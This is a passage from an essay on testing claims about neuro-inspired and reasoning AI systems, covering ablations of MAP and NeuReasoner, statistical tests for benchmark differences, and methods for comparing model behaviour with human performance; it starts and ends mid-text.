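- **No division of labour.** Give the model as many calls, and let it write as much text, without assigning any roles.

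Testers should write several versions of each prompt, because small changes in wording can affect the score by themselves. Ideally, they would not know which result the system's makers hope for.

#### The Modular Agentic Planner

*Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) describes the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP), which divides planning among six modules, each a separately prompted copy of a language model. A task decomposer sets an intermediate goal, and an actor proposes moves towards it. A monitor rejects moves that break the rules and tells the actor why. A predictor works out the state that each valid move would lead to, and an evaluator estimates how many steps would remain from there. The system looks a few moves ahead and picks the most promising move. An orchestrator decides when the system has reached the goal.

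One of the tests was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The problem was reworded to look unlike the original, so that GPT-4 was unlikely to recall a published solution. With three disks, MAP solved nearly seven times as many problems as GPT-4 did when simply asked for a solution. Its successful plans took 5.4 moves on average, compared with an optimum of 4.4. MAP also solved some four-disk problems, which none of its examples covered, while the baselines solved almost none.

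Mondal and colleagues ran several controls beyond removing modules. In one, several copies of GPT-4 without specialised roles debated the answer. In another, they gave MAP's prompts to a rival method that also searches ahead. They also explained to GPT-4 the strategy that MAP's task decomposer uses for the Tower of Hanoi, which improved GPT-4's results, but MAP still did better. These results and the ablations, in which each module played an important role, are good evidence that the arrangement of modules helped GPT-4. To attribute the improvement to the specialised roles themselves, a tester would also want the debating copies to make as many calls to GPT-4 as MAP does.

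The experiments also included versions of MAP with parts missing. MAP had no task decomposer on any of the route-finding problems, yet it solved every problem in the task of finding the shortest path to the larger of two rewards. It did not look ahead on the logistics and block-stacking problems, because that would have cost too much, and it still outperformed the baselines. So even when every module matters on one task, some may be unnecessary on another.

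The evidence for a specifically brain-inspired explanation is weaker. The modules already have ordinary names, so a neutral-name control would have few names to change. Mondal and colleagues trace the modules to both neuroscience and reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards. *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, the version that Webb and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, introduces the same functions as processes associated with particular brain regions. MAP's scores fit both descriptions equally well.

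The monitor would be the best module for a further test. Reinforcement learning already has standard counterparts for proposing moves, predicting and judging states, and setting subgoals, so the monitor depends most on the analogy with the brain. It also kept illegal moves out of MAP's plans. In the Tower of Hanoi, a few lines of ordinary code could check the rules instead. If MAP did equally well with that code, the experiment would confirm the value of checking moves, which planning software developers already knew.

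MAP is based on the observation that language models at the time could often perform these functions separately but struggled to coordinate them. A newer model may coordinate them without help, so researchers have to measure each module's contribution again whenever the underlying model changes.

#### Theory-of-mind terms in a prompt

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass*, came close to running a neutral-name control. They studied how well models understand emotions in text, images, sound and video, using prompts based on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. They compared three prompts. The first told the model to think step by step. The second set out a sequence of reasoning steps based on theory of mind but did not use its terms. The third added the terms relevant to each task. The second prompt consistently did better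 than the first, and the third did substantially better than the second.

The vocabulary appeared to help, but terms such as "belief" and "intention" also have everyday meanings that indicate what a model should look for. A fourth prompt could give the same guidance in plain words, for example with questions about what the speaker takes to be true and is trying to achieve. If it worked as well as the third prompt, the benefit would come from more specific instructions, not from the theory's terms.

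In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues trained a model with four kinds of reward, adding them one at a time. The reward for using the theory's terminology came last and raised the average score by about 0.7 points at each of three difficulty levels. The reward for correct answers had added 6 to 7 points. The comparison is uneven because the terminology reward had a tenth of the weight of the reward for correct answers and, since it was added last, was credited only with gains the other rewards hadn't already produced.

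Removing the reward for following the required structure lowered the average score by 8.5 to 9.6 points. Without that reward, the model stopped marking its answers in the required format, so the scoring program could not extract them. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much the reward helped reasoning. A tester should read some of the failed answers before concluding that a removed part was necessary for reasoning.

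#### NeuReasoner

NeuReasoner gives a model four prompts named after brain networks and six based on a theory of reasoning. It is a harder case because it makes 11 to 39 calls to the model for every decision. Javadov and colleagues recognised that the extra calls might explain its results, so they also tested the unaided model with the same number of calls. In one control, the model answered repeatedly and they took a majority vote. In the other, it repeatedly reconsidered its previous answer. They used tasks from cognitive psychology, such as choosing between slot machines whose payouts change, and scaled the scores so that random choices get 0 and the average person gets 1.

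With the 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen3, NeuReasoner beat both controls on four of six tasks. With the 32-billion-parameter version it beat them on all six, though it only narrowly beat the unaided model on a risk-taking task (0.055 to 0.051). The number of calls alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gains.

But the number of calls is a poor measure of computation. The unaided model writes one or two tokens per decision, while NeuReasoner writes about 3,900 with the smaller model and 9,000 with the larger one. If each vote is as short as the unaided model's usual answer, 39 votes come to fewer than 100 tokens. So NeuReasoner may have an advantage simply because it lets the model write out its reasoning.

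The model's built-in thinking mode comes closer, using 5,600 to 6,000 tokens per decision. Averaged over three model sizes, NeuReasoner scored clearly higher than thinking mode on four of seven tasks, lower on two and about the same on one. But thinking mode depends on additional training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompts either.

Javadov and colleagues also removed each of the ten prompts in turn. They conclude that all ten contributed overall, but their detailed results for four of the seven tasks suggest otherwise. The table shows the average change in score after each removal, in points on a scale where random choices score 0 and the average person scores 100.

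| Prompt removed | Based on | 8-billion model | 32-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Brain network | +1.9 | −1.9 |
| Multiple-demand | Brain network | +0.6 | +20.0 |
| Theory of mind | Brain network | +2.8 | +10.7 |
| Default-mode | Brain network | +4.4 | +9.5 |
| Expose presuppositions | Theory of reasoning | −29.6 | −14.5 |
| Pursue an answer | Theory of reasoning | −17.9 | −15.3 |
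| Reopen the inquiry | Theory of reasoning | −11.4 | +5.0 |
| Decompose the issue | Theory of reasoning | −6.2 | +8.5 |
| Check the resolution | Theory of reasoning | −0.9 | −2.9 |
| Surface the issue | Theory of reasoning | +15.8 | −3.3 |

Removing a brain-network prompt raised the score in seven of eight cases. The largest losses came from removing two of the prompts based on the theory of reasoning. The results are too noisy to conclude that the brain-network prompts do harm. Most of the 20-point gain from removing the multiple-demand prompt comes from a single task, on which the smaller model's score had a standard error of about 50 points. But the results also don't support the idea that the brain-network prompts are responsible for NeuReasoner's success.

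The model's use of the prompts also complicates the ablation. The larger model chose the multiple-demand prompt for at least 95% of its steps on six of the seven tasks, so it rarely used the prompts for the other brain networks on those tasks. On the task with changing slot machines, it chose the default-mode prompt for only 0.9% of its steps, yet removing that prompt raised its score by 41 points. One possible reason is that removing a prompt also changes the list of prompts the model reads and chooses from at every step.

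Removing one of the four brain prompts also leaves three that can do its work. Testing the brain-based division as a whole would require replacing all four with a single plain instruction of similar length. Javadov and colleagues did not remove prompts in groups or run a neutral-name control. Both would be fairly easy to add, since they published every prompt in full. The multiple-demand prompt would need little more than a new name, because most of it is already a plain-language request for constraints, options and intermediate values.

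## Deciding whether a difference is more than chance

Chance could explain many of the changes in NeuReasoner's scores, as well as any small difference between two systems. It affects a trained network's score in three ways. The test contains one sample of puzzles, and another sample might have been easier or harder. Training starts from random parameters, so a second run produces a different network. Developers also save copies of the network, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and the score depends on which checkpoint they test.

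A tester can estimate the effect of the choice of puzzles from a single set of results. Measuring the effect of the random start takes several training runs, and measuring the effect of the checkpoint takes scores from several checkpoints. None of these measurements can replace another. A system that always gives the same answers will get the same score each time it repeats a test, but it might do much worse on new puzzles.

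### The sample of puzzles

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unwritten set. The standard error measures how far a score typically lies from the system's true success rate on that larger set. If a system solves a share $p$ of $n$ puzzles, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a score of 32% on 100 puzzles, that is 4.7 percentage points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score includes the true rate in about 95% of such tests. In this example, the range is 23% to 41%.

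This simple range fails for very low and very high scores. For two right answers out of 100, it runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, and no system can solve fewer than zero puzzles. The Wilson interval avoids the problem by including every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that true rate. With $z = 1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

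This gives 0.6% to 7.0% for two out of 100, and about 24% to 42% for 32 out of 100.

HRM scored 41% on 400 public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 32% on 100 hidden ones. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives

$$z = \frac{0.41 - 0.32}{\sqrt{\frac{0.41 \times 0.59}{400} + \frac{0.32 \times 0.68}{100}}} \approx 1.7.$$

If HRM were equally good at both kinds of task, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 9% of the time. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when that probability is below 5%, which requires a $z$ of at least 1.96. The gap does not meet this threshold, and the 95% interval for the fall runs from −1 to 19 points, so the gap is weak evidence for or against a true fall. Even a clear fall would be ambiguous, because ARC Prize had not matched the two sets for difficulty.

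These formulas assume that each puzzle is independent of the others. But in ConceptARC, a system that has misunderstood a rule will probably fail all three test inputs that use it. Miller handles this by treating related questions as a cluster. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. In the HRM-Text experiments, the looped transformer beat the ordinary one on DROP by only 0.9 points, so that lead could easily be chance.

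### Two systems on the same puzzles

When two systems attempt the same puzzles, those that both solve or both fail provide no evidence about which system is better. McNemar's test uses only the rest. If system A alone solves $b$ puzzles and system B alone solves $c$, then

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}.$$

If the systems are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. Suppose A scores 41% and B scores 36% on the same 400 tasks, a net difference of 20 tasks. The strength of the evidence depends on how often they disagree:

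| Tasks on which they disagree | Only A is right | Only B is right | $z$ | Probability of such a gap if equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 2.6 | 1% |
| 120 | 70 | 50 | 1.8 | 7% |
| 190 | 105 | 85 | 1.5 | 15% |

The last row is the expected result if A's successes were unrelated to B's. Most systems find the same puzzles hard, so they disagree less often, which usually makes a paired test more sensitive than comparing the two overall scores. When ARC Prize replaced HRM with an ordinary transformer, the gap was about five points, but its analysis does not give the number of disagreements. Developers should publish the result for each puzzle so that others can run the test. With fewer than about 25 disagreements, the formula is unreliable, so testers should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. For example, a split at least as uneven as eight to two, in either direction,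 has a probability of 11%.

Miller also shows how to work out the necessary number of puzzles in advance. For answers that are right or wrong, the formula is approximately

$$n = \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2},$$

where $d$ is the expected share of disagreements and $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference is $\delta$. Detecting five points takes about 470 puzzles if the systems disagree on 15% of them, and 940 if they disagree on 30%. With only 100 puzzles, the true difference has to be about 11 or 15 points.

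A tester who makes many comparisons will find some significant differences by chance. The detailed ablation results for NeuReasoner cover ten prompts, four tasks and two models. That makes 80 comparisons, of which about four would pass the 5% threshold even if no prompt mattered. The tester should name the important comparisons beforehand or set a stricter threshold.

### Training the system more than once

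Testing on more puzzles does not reduce the variation between training runs. In *Speed is Confidence* (2026), a small recursive model scored between 96.2% and 97.6% on hard Sudokus, depending on the seed, which determines the random choices made in training. The scores typically differed from their average by about 0.6 points (the standard deviation). The test used 38,400 puzzles, so the standard error due to the puzzles was only 0.09 points. More precise results would require more training runs.

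Adding runs helps most when there are few, because two or three runs give a poor estimate of how much the scores vary. The next table shows how far apart the two systems' average scores would typically have to be for the difference to be significant, assuming a true standard deviation of two points for both.

| Training runs of each system | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6 points |
| 3 | 4.5 points |
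| 5 | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 1.9 points |

For small models, five runs of each system is a sensible minimum, or ten when their scores differ by only two or three points. The tester should report every run, since an average can hide one that failed completely. If the tester can afford only one run of each system, the results can still show that one trained network beats another, but not that its design is better.

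A claim about designs has to allow for chance variation in both the puzzles and the training runs. In the example with 60 disagreements, the standard error due to the puzzles is 1.9 points. If each system is trained five times and its scores have a standard deviation of two points, the training runs add a standard error of 1.3 points. The combined standard error is $\sqrt{1.9^2 + 1.3^2} = 2.3$ points, which reduces $z$ for a five-point gap from 2.6 to 2.2.

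#### Language models that answer differently each time

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right once and wrong the next time. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured this variation by giving nine models the same mathematics tests 20 times. Scores varied by up to 15 points on tests of 30 questions and up to 13 points on tests of 40. They recommend at least ten repetitions for tests this small. Repeating a test on one trained model does not replace repeating the training.

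Some published gains disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the models under uniform conditions. The developers of OpenRS, a family of models given extra training to improve their reasoning, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the retest on AIME 2024, a benchmark of 30 competition questions, the original model averaged 28.7% and the three OpenRS versions averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. None of the differences was significant. Another model with extra training, DeepScaleR, averaged 37.0%, and its improvement held up across the tests. These models are old, but the same problem can affect any small test.

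Repeating a test many times can also create false confidence. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that repeated runs on the same questions do not show how much the score depends on those questions. Two of the retested methods did better than the original model on AIME 2024, but the gains did not carry over significantly to the 2025 questions.

### Choosing a checkpoint

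The choice of checkpoint can matter far more than the choice of puzzles. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang tested a recurrent transformer on the same 500 Sudokus at several epochs (an epoch is normally one pass through the training data). The transformer solved 34.4% after epoch 2, 51.4% after epoch 4, 32.6% after epoch 5 and 25.4% after epoch 6. A second recurrent model fell from 48.4% to 9.6% between epochs 4 and 6. The standard error from the choice of puzzles is at most 2.2 percentage points, so these swings reflect real changes in the networks.

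Rodrigues and Kang identified the best checkpoint using the same 500 puzzles on which they reported its score. This biases that score upwards, as does reporting the best of many trained versions. Some of the peak may be real, since the network after epoch 4 probably is better at Sudoku, but nobody could have known to stop there without the test answers.

The recurrent transformer slightly outperformed HRM at its best checkpoint but would have been far behind at any of its other three, so the result does not show which model is better. The recurrent transformer's advantage over an ordinary single-pass transformer is secure, because the single-pass model never solved more than 0.4% of the puzzles at any checkpoint. Rodrigues and Kang report no repeated training runs for these baselines, so a different random start might also have changed the size of that advantage.

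To avoid the bias, a tester should choose the checkpoint and other settings using a validation set, a group of puzzles separate from the final test. The tester should have the same number of checkpoints to choose from for every system. Reporting the last checkpoint's results as well shows how each system performs if training simply runs to the end.

The last checkpoint can be much worse than the best. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, retrained the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simpler successor to HRM without the biological design. TRM reached 88.3% on hard Sudokus, but its accuracy collapsed late in training. Their model, STRM, did not collapse, and its best checkpoint beat TRM's by 3.8 points. With two training runs of each model, this gap is convincing only if scores vary little between runs. If the standard deviation between runs were 0.6 points, the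 gap would need to be 2.6 points, but if it were 2 points, the gap would need to be 8.6.

Averaging results over several checkpoints can be better than picking one. Wang compared two ways of training a model on 500 programming tasks. A paired test with one answer per task gave a $z$ of 1.7. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5, because much of the random variation cancelled out. However, the averaged result applies to that stretch of training, not to the single network that a developer would release.

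### When no difference appears

A result that is not significant does not show that two systems are equal. Suppose one system solves ten more puzzles than its rival on a test of 100, and there are 30 puzzles that only one of the two solves. McNemar's test gives a $z$ of 1.8, which is not significant. But ten points is a large gap, and the test was too small to show whether it was due to chance. If a lack of significance counted as equality, anyone could show that a brain-inspired part was useless by testing it on very few puzzles.

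To show that two systems are equal for practical purposes, a tester must first choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference too small to matter. The tester then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks whether all of it lies within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the tester checks each end separately, with a 5% risk of error at each.

In the test plan for the imaginary system with a hippocampus-like memory, the component claim fails if replacing the module lowers the score by less than five points. The whole interval around the measured loss must be below five points, not just the loss itself. The table shows four possible results, with intervals that include only the variation due to the puzzles.

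| Puzzles | Disagreements | Measured loss | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 60 | 1 point | −2.2 to 4.2 | Equivalent within five points |
| 400 | 120 | 1 point | −3.5 to 5.5 | Undecided |
| 400 | 60 | 5 points | 1.8 to 8.2 | The module helps, but perhaps by less than five points |
| 4,000 | 600 | 2 points | 1.0 to 3.0 | The module helps, but by less than five points |

Showing that two systems are equivalent also requires a fairly large test. If two equally good systems disagree on 15% of puzzles, a tester needs about 510 puzzles for an 80% chance of confirming that their scores are within five points of each other. If they disagree on 30%, the tester needs about 1,030.

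Readers can sometimes test for equivalence themselves using published results. Rodrigues and Kang describe two ways of disabling parts of HRM's internal state as equivalent because the difference between them was not significant. On mazes, the two methods lowered the share of valid paths by 2.99 and 3.35 points, and a difference this large would occur by chance 18% of the time. These figures imply a 90% interval for the difference of roughly −0.1 to 0.8 points. The two methods are therefore equivalent on mazes within a margin of one point, which is a stronger and more precise claim than a lack of significance.

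Testers have to write the margin into the plan before anyone sees the results, because a wide enough margin makes almost any two systems count as equivalent. The margin should also depend on the claim. If the makers say their memory module adds 20 points, a drop of less than five points without it would refute them. If they say it adds only four, a five-point margin is too wide, because the module could add all four points and still count as making no difference.

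## Comparing the system's behaviour with people's

Ablations and matched baselines compare a system with other machines, but the claim is that it reasons like a person. Equal accuracy can't support that claim, because a system and a person who each solve 80 of 100 puzzles may fail the same 20 or have no failures in common. A tester therefore needs the result for every puzzle, the wrong answers and some measure of effort, from both people and the system.

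### Collecting a fair human comparison

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a person, animal or machine knows (competence) from what it does in a test (performance). Babies' clumsiness hides their knowledge of gravity. They drop toys, but they stare longer at a puppet show when an unsupported object floats than when an object rests on a surface. Some differences in performance remain after a fairer test. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the ability.

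Firestone recommends making comparisons fairer by giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each. Results on grid puzzles show how much the format of a task can matter. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested OpenAI's o3 on the 480 test inputs of ConceptARC. It solved 77.1% when the grids were given as numbers and 5.6% when they were given as pictures. People, who saw pictures, solved 73%. The numerical format is the better test of whether o3 can find a rule, but pictures are the better test of a claim that it sees and reasons as people do.

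Testers can also make the opposite mistake and compare a machine with an idealised person. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes this bias as "anthropofabulation", and warns that critics who examine a machine's performance closely seldom examine the human standard with the same care. The remedy is to test real people on the same items, under conditions written down in advance:

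- Everyone gets the same instructions and worked examples. A system that has trained on 1,000 puzzles knows the format well, so people need some practice too.
- People and the system get the same number of answers per puzzle. If the system can store notes, people get pencil and paper.
- The time limit is generous, and the tester records how long each answer takes. In a logic task that Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues describe in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), people as a whole did no better than chance, but the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance when the problem was realistic.
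- The order of the puzzles varies from person to person. Otherwise, tiredness makes everyone fail the last few, and people look more alike than they are.

The report should include the spread between individuals. If half of the participants solve 95% of the puzzles and the other half solve 45%, the average is 70%, and a system that scores 70% would match the average without performing like any of the participants. Individual results also show how closely people agree with each other, which is the natural standard for judging how closely a system agrees with them.

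### Failing on the same problems

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure whether two solvers fail on the same items more often than chance would predict. Their measure, error consistency, uses a statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

Observed agreement is the share of items that both solvers get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share on which two unrelated solvers with the same accuracies, $p_1$ and $p_2$, would agree by chance, which is $p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. For two solvers who are each right 80% of the time, that is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. If they actually agree on 80% of the items,

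$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375.$$

Suppose the system and a person each fail 20 of 100 puzzles, and 10 of those failures are on the same puzzles. Two unrelated solvers with this accuracy would share about four failures. Kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for complete agreement, is 0.375 here. Unrelated solvers would get a kappa between about −0.2 and 0.2 in 95% of such tests, so 0.375 is unlikely to be due to chance.

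The puzzles have to be hard enough that the system and the person both fail some of them. If the system solves 95% and the person solves 80%, kappa cannot exceed 0.35, even if the person fails every puzzle that the system fails. A system that solves every puzzle always has a kappa of 0 when compared with a person who makes mistakes. A low kappa can therefore result simply from the system solving more puzzles than the person.

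Geirhos and colleagues consider similar errors necessary but not sufficient for two solvers to share a strategy. A neuro-inspired system also has to agree with people more than a conventional model does. Suppose kappa averages 0.45 between pairs of people, 0.30 between people and a matched transformer, and 0.31 between people and the neuro-inspired system. The system would resemble people to some extent, but its brain-inspired design would have contributed almost none of that resemblance.

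Geirhos and colleagues found something similar in image recognition. They compared people with 16 standard image networks and with CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that other researchers had described as the best current model of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. In two of three experiments with altered pictures, such as line drawings, the standard networks' agreement with people was close to zero, although agreement among the networks was even higher than agreement among people. CORnet-S behaved much like ResNet-50, a standard network without feedback. These networks are old, and recognising objects takes little reasoning, but the same comparison would work for a brain-inspired puzzle solver.

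Kappa is calculated only from whether each answer is right or wrong. If a person fails a mirroring puzzle by flipping the grid the wrong way and a system fails it by leaving a column blank, the two failures count as agreement. A tester should therefore also report how often shared failures produce the same wrong grid.

For a group of people, the tester can rank the puzzles by the share of people who solve them and by the share of the system's training runs that solve them, then correlate the two rankings. Large grids are hard for almost any solver, so the tester should compare puzzles of similar size. As with kappa, the system's correlation has to exceed that of a conventional model.

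### When belief interferes with logic

Some human mistakes are systematic enough to predict. In an example from Lampinen and colleagues, every student reads and some readers write essays. People often conclude that some students write essays, but this does not follow, because the readers who write essays might not include any students. People are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students are professors. Psychologists use the term "content effect" for this tendency to reason better when the logical answer agrees with what one already believes.

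Lampinen and colleagues tested people and five language models (Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and three versions of PaLM 2) on three logic tasks. They used newly written problems so that the models could not have memorised the answers.

| Task | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a comparison, such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…" | High accuracy, no significant content effect | High accuracy, no significant content effect |
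| Judge whether an argument is valid | More accurate when belief supports logic | More accurate when belief supports logic, in all five models |
| Choose which cards to turn over to check a rule | Near chance overall, but better with realistic rules | Generally more accurate than people, and better with realistic rules (clearly in three models, marginally in two) |

The third task is the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you have to turn over the D and the 7, but people tend to choose the D and the 3, the two cards the rule mentions. They do better when the rule is that people drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show a beer, a soda and two ages.

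People and models made different mistakes on this task. People more often chose the two cards that match the rule, while the models more often included a card like the F, which cannot break the rule. The models' pattern of errors depended partly on how Lampinen and colleagues scored the answers, and was sometimes closer to people's under another scoring method. People also clicked on one card at a time and could reconsider, whereas the models had to name both cards at once.

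Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for the models' content effects, neither of which requires a component modelled on the brain. The models may have copied human mistakes from their training text, or they may have learned, as people do, to rely on belief because believable conclusions are usually true.

These results set a baseline for neuro-inspired systems. A content effect in HRM-Text would be evidence for its two-level design only if it resembled the human effect more closely than the effect in the transformer trained on the same text. This test doesn't apply to the original HRM, which was trained only on puzzles that contain nothing about students or seas.

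### Time and steps

If a system goes through the same steps as a person, it should need more of them on problems that take people longer. A tester can easily check this in reasoning models by counting the tokens of intermediate text they write before answering. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem. Within each type, the models wrote more on problems that took people longer. Across types, arithmetic took people the least time and the models the fewest tokens, while ARC puzzles took the most of both.

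For one of those models, DeepSeek-R1, Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that the correlation between the model's tokens and human response times was 0.57 on average within a type of problem and 0.97 across types. The correlation across types is less impressive than it looks, because it summarises only seven points and almost any solver would need longer for an ARC grid than for a sum. The correlation within types is better evidence, but it accounts for only about a third of the variation in human response times.

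Problem length alone can make a model's token count correlate with people's response times, because long problems take people longer to read and may also lead models to write more. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), a study of inferring explanations from evidence, problem length had a correlation of 0.67 with response times. If token count were equally correlated with length, tokens and times would have a correlation of about 0.45 (0.67 × 0.67) even with nothing else in common. Any comparison of effort therefore needs to control for length. The study did this statistically and still found a clear relationship for the model GPT-OSS-120B.

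Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem can reveal a difference between models and people that a correlation across problems cannot detect. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that five reasoning models and people all took longer on harder problems. But on the same problem, models usually wrote more when they got it wrong than when they got it right, whereas people spent less time on their wrong answers. One plausible reason is that people give up or guess, while a model continues until it produces an answer.

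#### Disagreement over what the correlation means

Hu and Wang summarise three objections to the work of de Varda and colleagues. Vankov and colleagues found that changing a model's effort setting hardly affected its accuracy and that models wrote at length even about 2 + 2, so token counts might reflect wordiness. Yueqing Hu, who co-wrote *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, argued that the written steps might not represent the computation that produces the answer. Dujmović argued that two things, such as a bird and a car, can behave alike through unrelated mechanisms. De Varda and colleagues replied that the likeness is real but lies in what a problem demands, not in the algorithm that solves it. This reply answers Dujmović's objection by giving up the claim that the models' reasoning process is like people's.

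Hu and Wang then tested two GPT-OSS models on six types of problem at three effort settings. The correlations with human response times hardly changed between settings, which Hu and Wang take as evidence that the models learn in training how to distribute their effort. But the setting barely changed how much the models wrote, especially on arithmetic, so the correlations were unlikely to change much anyway. The statistical tests were also inconclusive.

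Their arithmetic results are more informative. The models wrote more for the harder version of a problem in 47 of 48 comparisons, which would not happen if they were simply wordy on every problem. People were also significantly slower when a sum required carrying if it was written in numerals, but not if it was written in words. The larger model showed the same pattern. This is weaker evidence of a detailed match, because an effect that is significant in only one format may still be equally large in both.

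Hu and Wang also cite an earlier experiment on models trained to imitate the written reasoning of another model. The imitators kept the long, step-by-step style, but their average correlation with human response times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they had learned from. Text that looks like human deliberation is therefore a poor guide to whether a model puts more effort into the problems people find harder.

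#### Measuring effort without words

Many neuro-inspired systems produce no text, so the tester has to count internal steps. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* shows how to do this for an agent that can pause to imagine a sequence of moves before acting. The number of imagined sequences serves as its thinking time. Because a person and an agent may take different routes to a goal and so face different decisions, the researchers made the agent follow each person's route. At every position, they compared how long the person had paused with how likely the agent was to imagine a sequence.

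The same method could work for a system with a variable number of passes, although HRM's solutions to hard Sudokus are so short that there may be little variation to compare. HRM-Text uses a fixed number of steps per token, so a tester could count only the tokens in its answers.

### Whether people and models state the same rule

A solver can produce the right grid from a rule that the puzzle's designer did not intend. One ConceptARC task shows rows of colours and asks for the colour in the middle. A person described the rule in those terms, but Claude Sonnet 4, which received the colours as numbers, took the least frequent values, sorted them and returned the second smallest. Its rule fitted all the demonstrations and happened to give the right answer.

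Beger and colleagues asked three models to state their rule along with each grid, and compared these rules with ones that people had written in an earlier study. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into intended rules, unintended rules that still fit the demonstrations, and wrong rules. The table shows results for models that were given the grids as numbers and could run code, while people worked from pictures.

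| Solver | Right grids | Right grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

People also wrote more often about objects and shapes, and the models about cells, rows and values. When given the puzzles as pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced the right grid for only 29.2%, so grid accuracy understated how often it had found the rule.

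The gap between people and models is probably real, but its size is uncertain. About 19% of the human rules for right answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of them had been unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the comparison depends heavily on complete human data. People might also use number tricks if they saw numbers, but nobody has tested this. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may state different rules.

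A stated rule is also only indirect evidence of how a solver reached its answer. Beger and colleagues found that over 90% of the grids followed from the stated rules, which makes the rules more credible. But when they ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, its three rules fell into the same category on only about 55% of the puzzles. A model may therefore not solve a given puzzle the same way each time.

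Systems such as HRM cannot state a rule, so a tester can instead build an input on which the candidate rules disagree. In the middle-colour puzzle, for example, the intended answer for a row with the values 3, 1 and 2 is 1, while Claude's rule gives 2. People and the system can both attempt a set of such inputs, and their answers show which rule each has followed.

### How many examples each needs

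People often learn an unfamiliar task from very few examples, so a system that reasons as they do should improve at a similar rate. A tester can give separate groups of people one, two, three or four demonstrations of a rule, do the same with the system, and compare the two learning curves. For games, the tester can measure success after each minute or attempt. *Human-like learning in reasoning models*, by Botos, Kumar and colleagues, uses records of people playing unfamiliar games to evaluate a large reasoning model alongside agents that learn by trial and error and agents that plan with an explicit model of the game.

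The comparison is about learning within the task, since every adult brings experience to a puzzle. A system may need only one demonstration of a rule because it has trained on thousands of similar grids, while people may need only one because they have handled objects all their lives. The tester should therefore include some rules that are unusual for both, and check whether people and the system need extra demonstrations for the same rules.

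### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) presents Centaur, the most ambitious attempt to make a model behave like people. Centaur is the language model Llama 3.1 70B trained further on human decisions, and its design isn't brain-inspired. The training data, Psych-101, contain about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text. Most of the experiments are about learning and decision-making, such as choosing repeatedly between slot machines. The extra training added only 0.15% to Llama's parameter count.

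Binz and colleagues kept 10% of the participants out of training and measured how well Centaur predicted their choices. They used the negative log-likelihood, averaged over all choices. For a choice to which the model gave probability $p$, this is $-\ln p$, so lower values mean better predictions. They also tested Centaur on experiments unlike those in its training data.

| Held-out material | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological model |
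|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
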